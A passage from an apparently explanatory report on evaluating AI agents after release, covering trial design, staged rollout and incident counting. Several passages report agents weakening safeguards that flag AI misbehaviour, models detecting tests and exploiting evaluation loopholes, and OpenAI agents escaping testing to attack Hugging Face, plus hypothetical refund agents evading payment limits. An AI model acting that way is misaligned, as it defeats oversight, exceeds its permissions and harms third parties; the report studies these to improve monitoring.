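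Wang and colleagues then divided the agent's 11,069 chats by how they went and compared each kind with similar chats handled by the control group.

| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.858 lower | No significant change |
| Software passed on a technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
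| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points lower, weak evidence |
| Software passed on an annoyed customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.928 lower | 6 points higher |

The annoyed customers had the worst results. The conversation had usually gone on for a while before the software brought in a worker, and the workers who took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in earlier. Pay may also have contributed, since the study mentions a quality bonus only for chats outside the agent's remit.

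However, randomisation doesn't protect these comparisons, because Alibaba assigned workers at random but customers became annoyed later, during the chat. The researchers matched each of these chats with a control chat on 12 characteristics, such as the customer's history and the type of problem. But a chat selected because the customer got angry will still tend to look worse than one selected without regard to anger, even if the agent didn't cause the anger. The true harm to these customers is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

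When each fall in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, the chats that the agent finished alone seem to account for about two thirds of the total fall, and those with annoyed customers for less than a fifth. Wang and colleagues think customers whose chats the agent finished alone may have disliked its style, since they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

The trial also does not show how the agent would perform on a larger scale. Each worker supervised only about 37 of the agent's chats in 17 days, and might have less attention for each one if the agent handled half of all chats. The three main outcomes (duration, ratings and repeat contacts) would not show whether a refund was too large. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. The agent is now more than two years old.

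### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

A trial with job applicants had more favourable results. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 67,056 randomised applications, of which 53,660 went directly to either a person or the agent.

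The firm offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the agent and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the agent were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These figures include the about 5% of applicants who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the 7% for whom the agent had technical problems.

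Job offers are a weak outcome here, because recruiters knew who had conducted each interview. They gave higher scores to applicants interviewed by the agent than to those they had interviewed themselves, and this may be because they had better information or because they judged the agent's interviews more leniently. In either case, more offers would lead to more hires, so the 12% rise in offers could explain much of the 18% rise in job starts. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* found no decline in the productivity of the workers hired, which makes leniency alone a less likely explanation.

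In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the agent reported discrimination based on gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants also found the agent less natural to talk to. The survey covers only what applicants noticed, so it can't rule out a bias that affected who got a job.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse than it did. About 60% had predicted lower-quality interviews, and about half had predicted that fewer hires would stay. METR's developers overestimated AI, while these recruiters underestimated it, so a manager can't correct staff predictions by always adjusting them in the same direction.

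The result applies to one firm and one kind of job. Google Cloud's research programme helped fund the study, and Jabarian later accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

### A trial of the refund agent

Suppose a large shop with 40 support teams wants to know whether to give all of them the refund agent. Its trial assigns 20 teams to use the agent and 20 to carry on as usual, and counts each team's first 50 refund requests after the start date, or 2,000 in all. The field study rated earlier with PRECIS-2 assigned individual requests to the agent or to staff. That would be a poor choice here if the agent changes how staff handle their other work, as it did at Alibaba.

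Those 2,000 requests carry less information than 2,000 independent ones, because requests handled by the same team tend to turn out alike. One team may have an excellent manager, and another may serve a region where parcels often go missing. The intra-team correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. The design effect is the factor by which it reduces the useful sample size:

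design effect = 1 + (requests per team − 1) × intra-team correlation

With 50 requests per team and a correlation of 0.05 within teams, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The trial's 2,000 requests therefore provide about as much information as 2,000 / 3.45, or 580, independent requests. If staff settle 80% of refunds correctly, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 6.5 points. An analyst who ignored the grouping by team would report 3.5 points and might mistake a chance difference for a real one.

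Collecting more requests from the same teams would help little. With 500 requests per team, the shop would have 20,000 requests but only as much information as about 770 independent requests would provide. Doubling the number of teams to 80, with 50 requests each, would provide as much information as about 1,160. If the shop has no more teams, it can measure each team's success rate before the trial and compare the changes in those rates. Alibaba did this with two weeks of earlier data on each worker.

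The shop should settle the other choices before the trial starts.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Comparator | Staff work as they do now, with all the tools they already use |
| Which requests count | Software enters every refund request automatically, so staff can't withhold any |
| Primary outcome | The customer receives the right amount within 30 days without asking again |
| Harm outcome | Staff or agent pay the wrong person, reveal a customer's details or break a payment limit |
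| Main analysis | Every request counts in its team's assigned group, including those the agent hands to staff |
| Model updates | The vendor keeps one version of the model in place until every team has received its 50 requests |

Control teams can still use AI. If they already use a chatbot to draft replies, they should keep it, because the shop wants to know what the agent adds to the way it works now. Banning AI would also risk the problems that METR had. But the shop must stop control teams from using the refund agent, and it should record how often agent teams switch theirs off.

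The guidelines call for one primary outcome, chosen in advance, because a shop that measures ten outcomes and reports the best one will often find an improvement by chance. The people who check the refunds shouldn't know which group handled them. The shop should also compare the teams' other work, such as delivery questions, because freeing staff from refunds may improve it.

Both groups need the same checks for harm, because staff also sometimes pay the wrong people. Even if the agent teams handled their 1,000 requests without a serious error, that wouldn't establish that such errors are rare. The true rate could still be about 1% if serious errors cluster within teams as strongly as ordinary ones. The shop therefore needs a rule for stopping early. For example, it could suspend the agent after three confirmed serious errors, or immediately if the agent deliberately gets round a payment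 limit. Somebody with no stake in the agent's success should apply the rule.

Even a much larger trial can leave a benefit or harm uncertain when bad outcomes are uncommon. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, with or without advice from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with advice and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure with advice could have been from 45% lower to 8% higher. An independent review of adverse events found no sign of a safety problem.

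The refund trial also has to be large enough to inform the decision. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of about 9 points at the usual significance threshold, or about 12 points at the stricter 0.005 recommended in the guidelines. The stricter threshold makes sense for a published claim that others will build on. A shop making a decision it can reverse can act on weaker evidence, but it should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the agent's cost.

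The guidelines also suggest wording for the result that makes overclaiming harder. With invented numbers, the shop might report that in its 40 teams, assignment to the agent raised the share of refunds settled correctly by 4 percentage points compared with usual work, with an interval from 2.5 points lower to 10.5 points higher. This wording makes it clear that the result does not prove that "the agent works". The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes trials better.

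### Keeping up with new models

The shop's vendor may replace the model soon after the trial ends, or even before the 30-day follow-up is over. According to the guidelines, AI changes faster than researchers usually run experiments.

However, trials with quick outcomes can be short. The trial of the new support agent took eight days, Alibaba's took 17 days, and the Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks. Publication often takes longer. Wang and colleagues' paper is dated May 2026, 21 months after the experiment ended. Outsiders who rely on published trials have to wait, but a shop that runs its own trial can use the results at once.

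A shop can also test a policy for using agents instead of a particular model. The policy might be to use the vendor's latest version once it has passed the shop's own safety tests, and to send all refunds above £200 to staff. The trial then measures the results of following the policy, even if the model changes halfway through. The shop has to write the update rule in advance, and record which version handled each request so that it can separate the results by version. This approach suits a longer trial, but the short first trial is better run on a single version.

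If the shop staggers the rollout, it can keep measuring the agent's effect as more teams receive it. After the first trial, the 20 control teams could receive the agent in random order, five every two weeks. Teams still waiting would be compared with teams that already have it. Teams may accept this more readily than being refused the agent permanently, since everyone gets it within a few weeks. The analysis must compare teams in the same week, because a rise in disputed refunds after Christmas would otherwise look like an effect of the agent.

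Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended, which left no control group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the company had done the same after an earlier trial of an AI assistant with 5,940 workers. Any later version could then only be compared with an earlier one or with data from before the launch.

A standing control group avoids this. The shop could keep sending a random 5% of requests to staff after the rollout. If it handles 100,000 requests a year, that is 1,250 every three months. Auditing these and an equal number of the agent's requests would measure the difference between staff and agent with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If an update made the agent much worse than staff, the shop would find out within three months.

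This comparison is less complete than the team trial because the same staff work alongside the agent, so it leaves out any benefit to their other work. Staff who rarely handle refunds may also get worse at them, which would make the agent look better even if it hadn't improved. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about workers who only supervise an agent. The shop could limit the problem by giving the control requests to a few people who handle refunds every day, and by rotating them so that the comparison doesn't depend on their individual skill.

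If the agent is better, keeping a control group to measure the difference also means giving some customers worse service. The shop can shrink the group once several updates have passed without trouble, but it should be slow to abolish it, because a control group is harder to recreate than to keep. METR's second trial suggests that people who are used to AI may not be willing to go back to working without it.

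## Monitoring and observational studies after release

A shop that keeps a control group after the rollout can find out that its agent has become worse than its staff, but not why. One possible reason is that the shop's customers or systems have changed. The last of the five premises needed to predict performance in deployment from a benchmark score was that deployment conditions stay the same, which nobody can test before release.

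Software that passed every test can still fail when its environment changes. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory. Requirements can also change. An agent may have to make its first four-figure refund before its owners realise that somebody should approve large payments.

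A shop that monitors its refund agent has to separate changes in the requests from changes in the agent. Suppose the agent settled 88% of requests correctly in March and 84% in November, and the vendor updated the model in July. The shop then replays November's requests with the March version, which gets only 80% right. This means that harder requests lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points and the update raised it by 4. Without this comparison, the shop might blame the update for the decline, but it can make the comparison only if the vendor still offers the old version.

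### What surveillance finds that trials miss

Drug regulators monitor medicines after approval because trials are usually too small and too short to reveal every harm. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, after about 10,000 infants had received it in trials. Within a year, doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Later studies put the risk at very roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so researchers would have expected about one extra case in the trials, which they couldn't have distinguished from the cases that occur anyway.

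An agent's harms can likewise be too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. Monitoring after release can also detect harms that nobody thought to measure, if staff and customers have somewhere to report them.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is a further reason to monitor models after release, and it doesn't apply to medicines.

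### Counting harms

A surveillance system needs a case definition, a rule for deciding what counts as an event. If the shop asks for reports of "problems with the agent", one employee will report a rude reply and another will report only a lost payment. A usable definition might be that payment records show money going to someone other than the person owed it. This definition also works for refunds that staff handle.

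The count then needs a comparison period and a denominator, which is the number of requests in which the event could have happened. Suppose the agent paid the wrong person 15 times in 50,000 requests, and staff had done so 12 times in 60,000 the year before. The rates are 30 and 20 per 100,000. With so few cases, the agent's true rate could be anything from 30% below the staff's to about three times as high. The comparison is also unfair if the shop began looking for wrong payments only when it introduced the agent, because the earlier count will be too low.

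Voluntary reports are easy to collect and can reveal unexpected problems, but they can misrepresent how common each problem is. Suppose a shop's agent underpays 100 customers and overpays another 100. If 90% of the underpaid customers complain and 10% of the overpaid ones do, the shop receives 90 complaints about underpayment and 10 about overpayment. An engineer who relies on those counts will make the agent pay customers more, even though the two errors are equally common.

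The shop therefore also has to search for cases. For rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the log search to miss as few cases as possible. People can check the flagged cases by hand because there won't be many real ones.

The overlap between two sources roughly indicates how many cases both missed. Suppose complaints reveal 12 wrong payments, a log search reveals 10, and 4 appear in both. The log search found a third of the cases known from complaints. If it found a third of all cases, there are about 30, and the shop has found 18 of them. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that the two sources are independent. If both tend to catch the most obvious cases, the true number is higher than the estimate.

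Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Companies should keep logs and filters where agents can't change them.

### Releasing an agent in stages

A shop can limit the damage from surprises by giving its agent real work gradually. It starts with deployment simulation, in which the agent is tested on replayed past requests. Next comes shadow running, in which the agent sees live requests and proposes actions but can't take them, while staff serve customers as usual. The agent then handles a small random share of requests itself. If the results remain good, the shop increases the share in steps, while staying ready to roll back to the previous version or return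 the work to staff.

The table shows how this might work in a shop with 100,000 requests a year. The last two columns give the chance that a harm will occur at least once during each stage, if it can occur at that stage.

| Stage | Requests | What it can reveal for the first time | Harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests | Harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 2,000 | Wrong decisions on familiar requests | 86% | 18% |
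| Shadow running for four weeks | 7,700 | Trouble with current requests and with reading live data | Over 99% | 54% |
| 1% of requests for four weeks | 77 | Customers' reactions, and payments that go wrong as the agent makes them | 7% | 1% |
| 10% of requests for eight weeks | 1,540 | Strain on the staff who take over difficult cases | 79% | 14% |
| All requests for three months | 25,000 | Slow changes, such as customers learning to exploit the agent | Over 99% | 92% |

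Shadow running covers a hundred times as many requests as the first live stage, so it is much better for finding rare wrong decisions. But it can't reveal that the agent pays twice when the payment system times out, because the agent makes no payments during shadow running. It also can't test whole conversations, because the customer responds to the staff member's reply even when the agent proposed a different one. The shop also needs someone to judge disagreements between the agent and staff, since the staff may be wrong.

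The first live stage is too small to measure rare harms. It can catch common faults, because a problem that affects 5% of requests has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 77 requests. A shop that moves to full release after four weeks at 1% of traffic without a visible problem has learned little except that the agent doesn't fail frequently.

A rollback stops further harm but doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out. It also works only if the previous version is still available or there are still enough trained staff to do the work.

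The shop needs to decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback. If it compares the agent with staff every week and acts on any difference significant at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks, even if the two perform equally well. Testing at the 0.25% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes the shop slower to notice a real decline. Serious harms need a different rule, because more people would be harmed while the shop waited for a statistically significant result.

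After a rollback, the work may move to another AI system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026. In the following week, certain training workloads used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. A shop that withdraws its refund agent should check whether staff have started pasting customers' messages into a chatbot instead.

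### How OpenAI's agents did on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) provides some of the most detailed figures on how often agents succeed at work that people actually wanted done. It covers the coding agents that OpenAI's research staff use. According to EconoTimes, the share of tasks these agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23% to an estimated 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

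Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. A company that used the 46% figure to predict success on either kind of task would be far off.

OpenAI's figure of nearly half is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, not of all research tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The two percentages can't be compared, because an agent could succeed at half of the tasks people give it and still do very little of the total work.

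According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated its method before the November comparison, so the details may differ. Leaving out uncertain cases can make a large difference. If the classifier reached no verdict on 30% of tasks and 46% of the others succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The reported rate could well be too high, because a task that a researcher abandons probably leaves less evidence than one that ends in working code.

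The classifier may also be wrong about the tasks it does judge. In Im's customer service tests, one model judge passed most of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures. The obvious way to check the classifier is to ask a random sample of researchers, a few weeks later, whether they used the result.

The figures would be higher if they included tasks completed with human help. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting these tasks therefore more than doubles the success rate. The higher rate would matter more to an employer whose staff are available to help, as long as the employer counted their time as a cost.

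Measures of activity are harder to interpret than success rates. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but switching to more expensive models can raise that figure even if no more work gets done. Researchers also ran more experiments in 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably by then.

A decline in requests for technical help is more persuasive than a simple count of agent sessions. OpenAI found that its researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. It also looked for the most obvious alternative explanation, that the questions had moved to another channel run by people, and as far as it knows, they had not.

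### Confounding by task choice

When staff choose which tasks to delegate, an agent's success rate can change because the tasks changed, even if the agent didn't. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so better agents may not fully explain the rise in success.

The variation between tasks shows how large this effect could be. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and writing code to run models, and the success rates stayed at 79% and 25%. If they delegated only code writing in March, and monitoring made up 39% of the tasks by October, the overall rate would rise from 25% to 46%. This would account for almost the whole reported increase, even if the agents had not improved.

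Agents can improve without raising their overall success rate if users give them harder tasks. For example, suppose the success rate rises from 50% to 70% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks grows from 20% to 70%. The overall rate stays at 42%. A shift this extreme is unlikely, but OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which could hide progress in the same way. The report also found a notable increase in monitoring between January and August.

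Much of the rise at OpenAI is probably real, since scores on fixed sets of tasks such as the Remote Labor Index also climbed steeply in 2026. But the agents may have improved by more or less than the 23-point increase indicates.

An analyst can reduce the problem by reweighting both months to the same mix of tasks, but this corrects only for recorded task types. Within the "monitoring" type, for example, researchers may have kept the difficult runs for themselves in March and delegated them in October, or the reverse. Rerunning March's tasks with October's agents would hold the tasks fixed, as far as the old code can be restored. Randomisation would also deal with unrecorded differences, if researchers accepted it.

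Staff could also list their tasks before deciding which to delegate. The company would then know what share went to agents. People probably delegate the easiest tasks first, so if that share and the success rate both rise, easier tasks become a less convincing explanation for the higher success rate.

Comparisons with an earlier period have the same weakness even when the tasks are fixed. The Rundown AI describes an assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and other things may have changed at Anthropic over the same period.

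How often people correct the output is another common measure that depends on the task. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise. A user may not follow up because the answer was good, the question was easy, or they didn't notice a mistake. The study covers chats, not agents, and all three researchers have ties to OpenAI. But a company that counts corrections to an agent's work will have the same difficulty interpreting a lack of corrections.

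### What incident reports leave out

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but only of very serious ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

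Under the California law, losing control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A refund agent that pays the wrong person, or splits a payment to avoid asking a manager, falls far below these thresholds.

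California's reporting form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a field for the number of tasks the model had performed. The law also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Legislators will receive an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to an official listing for the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

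New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by the news site The Paypers.

Calculating an incident rate requires usage figures as well as incident counts. Suppose one developer reports four incidents in 2 million agent tasks and another reports two in 200,000. The first has twice as many incidents but a fifth of the rate, at 2 per million tasks compared with 10. A reader who sees only the counts would conclude that the first developer's agents are more dangerous.

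Differences in how thoroughly developers search for incidents make the comparison even less reliable. If the first developer finds 80% of its incidents and the second finds 20%, the true rates are 2.5 and 50 per million. A rising count can mean that agents are causing more harm, that people are using them more, or that someone has started looking for incidents.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates both problems. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the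 state claims that the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. If that is right, anyone relying on OpenAI's disclosures would have known of about a third of them.

Even the full count doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents escape, because it doesn't include the number of test runs. Eighty escapes in 100,000 runs would be a thousand times the rate of eighty in 100 million. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the July attack from the victim, Hugging Face, days after the attack began. OpenAI's own monitoring had missed it, so a developer needs reports from victims as well as its own monitoring.

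Counts are still useful because even a single well-described incident can show that a kind of harm is possible, and testers can then test for it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the assumptions about the environment or the tests.

### What a post-deployment study should report

Readers need enough detail to calculate a rate and compare it with the earlier forecast. The shop's report on its agent's first three months might contain the following, with numbers invented for illustration.

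| Item | Refund agent, January to March |
|---|---|
| Version and harness | Version 3 of the model until February 14, then version 4, with the same instructions, tools and payment limit |
| Requests received | 24,000 |
| Exclusions | 4,000 refunds above £200, which staff always handle, and 1,000 requests that went to staff as a control group |
| Human corrections | Of its 19,000 requests, the agent passed 2,850 (15%) to staff, who also corrected 570 (3%) of its decisions |
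| Outcomes at a later date | After 30 days, 83% of 1,000 audited agent requests and 80% of the 1,000 control requests had ended with the right refund and no further contact |
| Harms | Four payments to the wrong person, or 21 per 100,000 requests, and none in the control group |
| Near misses | 11 unauthorised payments that the system or a member of staff stopped, or 58 per 100,000, and none in the control group |
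| Earlier forecast | Replay had predicted 86% correct and 10 wrong payments per 100,000 |

The shop should save the agent's exact instructions along with the version dates. Kirgis and colleagues found that an agent's input can be hard to reconstruct when the harness, the model's developer and the task each supply part of it.

Some apparent successes turn out later to be failures. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. A count of successes on the day of release would have included those three. Errors in refunds can take longer to appear, since a customer may not dispute a payment until the next bank statement arrives.

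Near misses are unsafe steps that something stopped before they did harm. They are usually more common than harms, so a change in their rate may show up sooner. But the shop has to count them the same way throughout, because a new payment limit would turn some harms into near misses without any change in the agent's behaviour.

A thousand requests are too few to detect such rare errors reliably, so the control group's clean record doesn't show that staff are safer than the agent.

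The forecast for correct refunds was 3 points too high, slightly more than the audit's margin of error of 2.3 points. The rate of wrong payments was about double the forecast, but with only four cases the true rate could be from 6 to 54 per 100,000, so the forecast of 10 may have been right. The shop should record each forecast before release and publish it even when it proves wrong. After several versions, the shop will know whether its replays usually err in the same direction and can adjust the next forecast.
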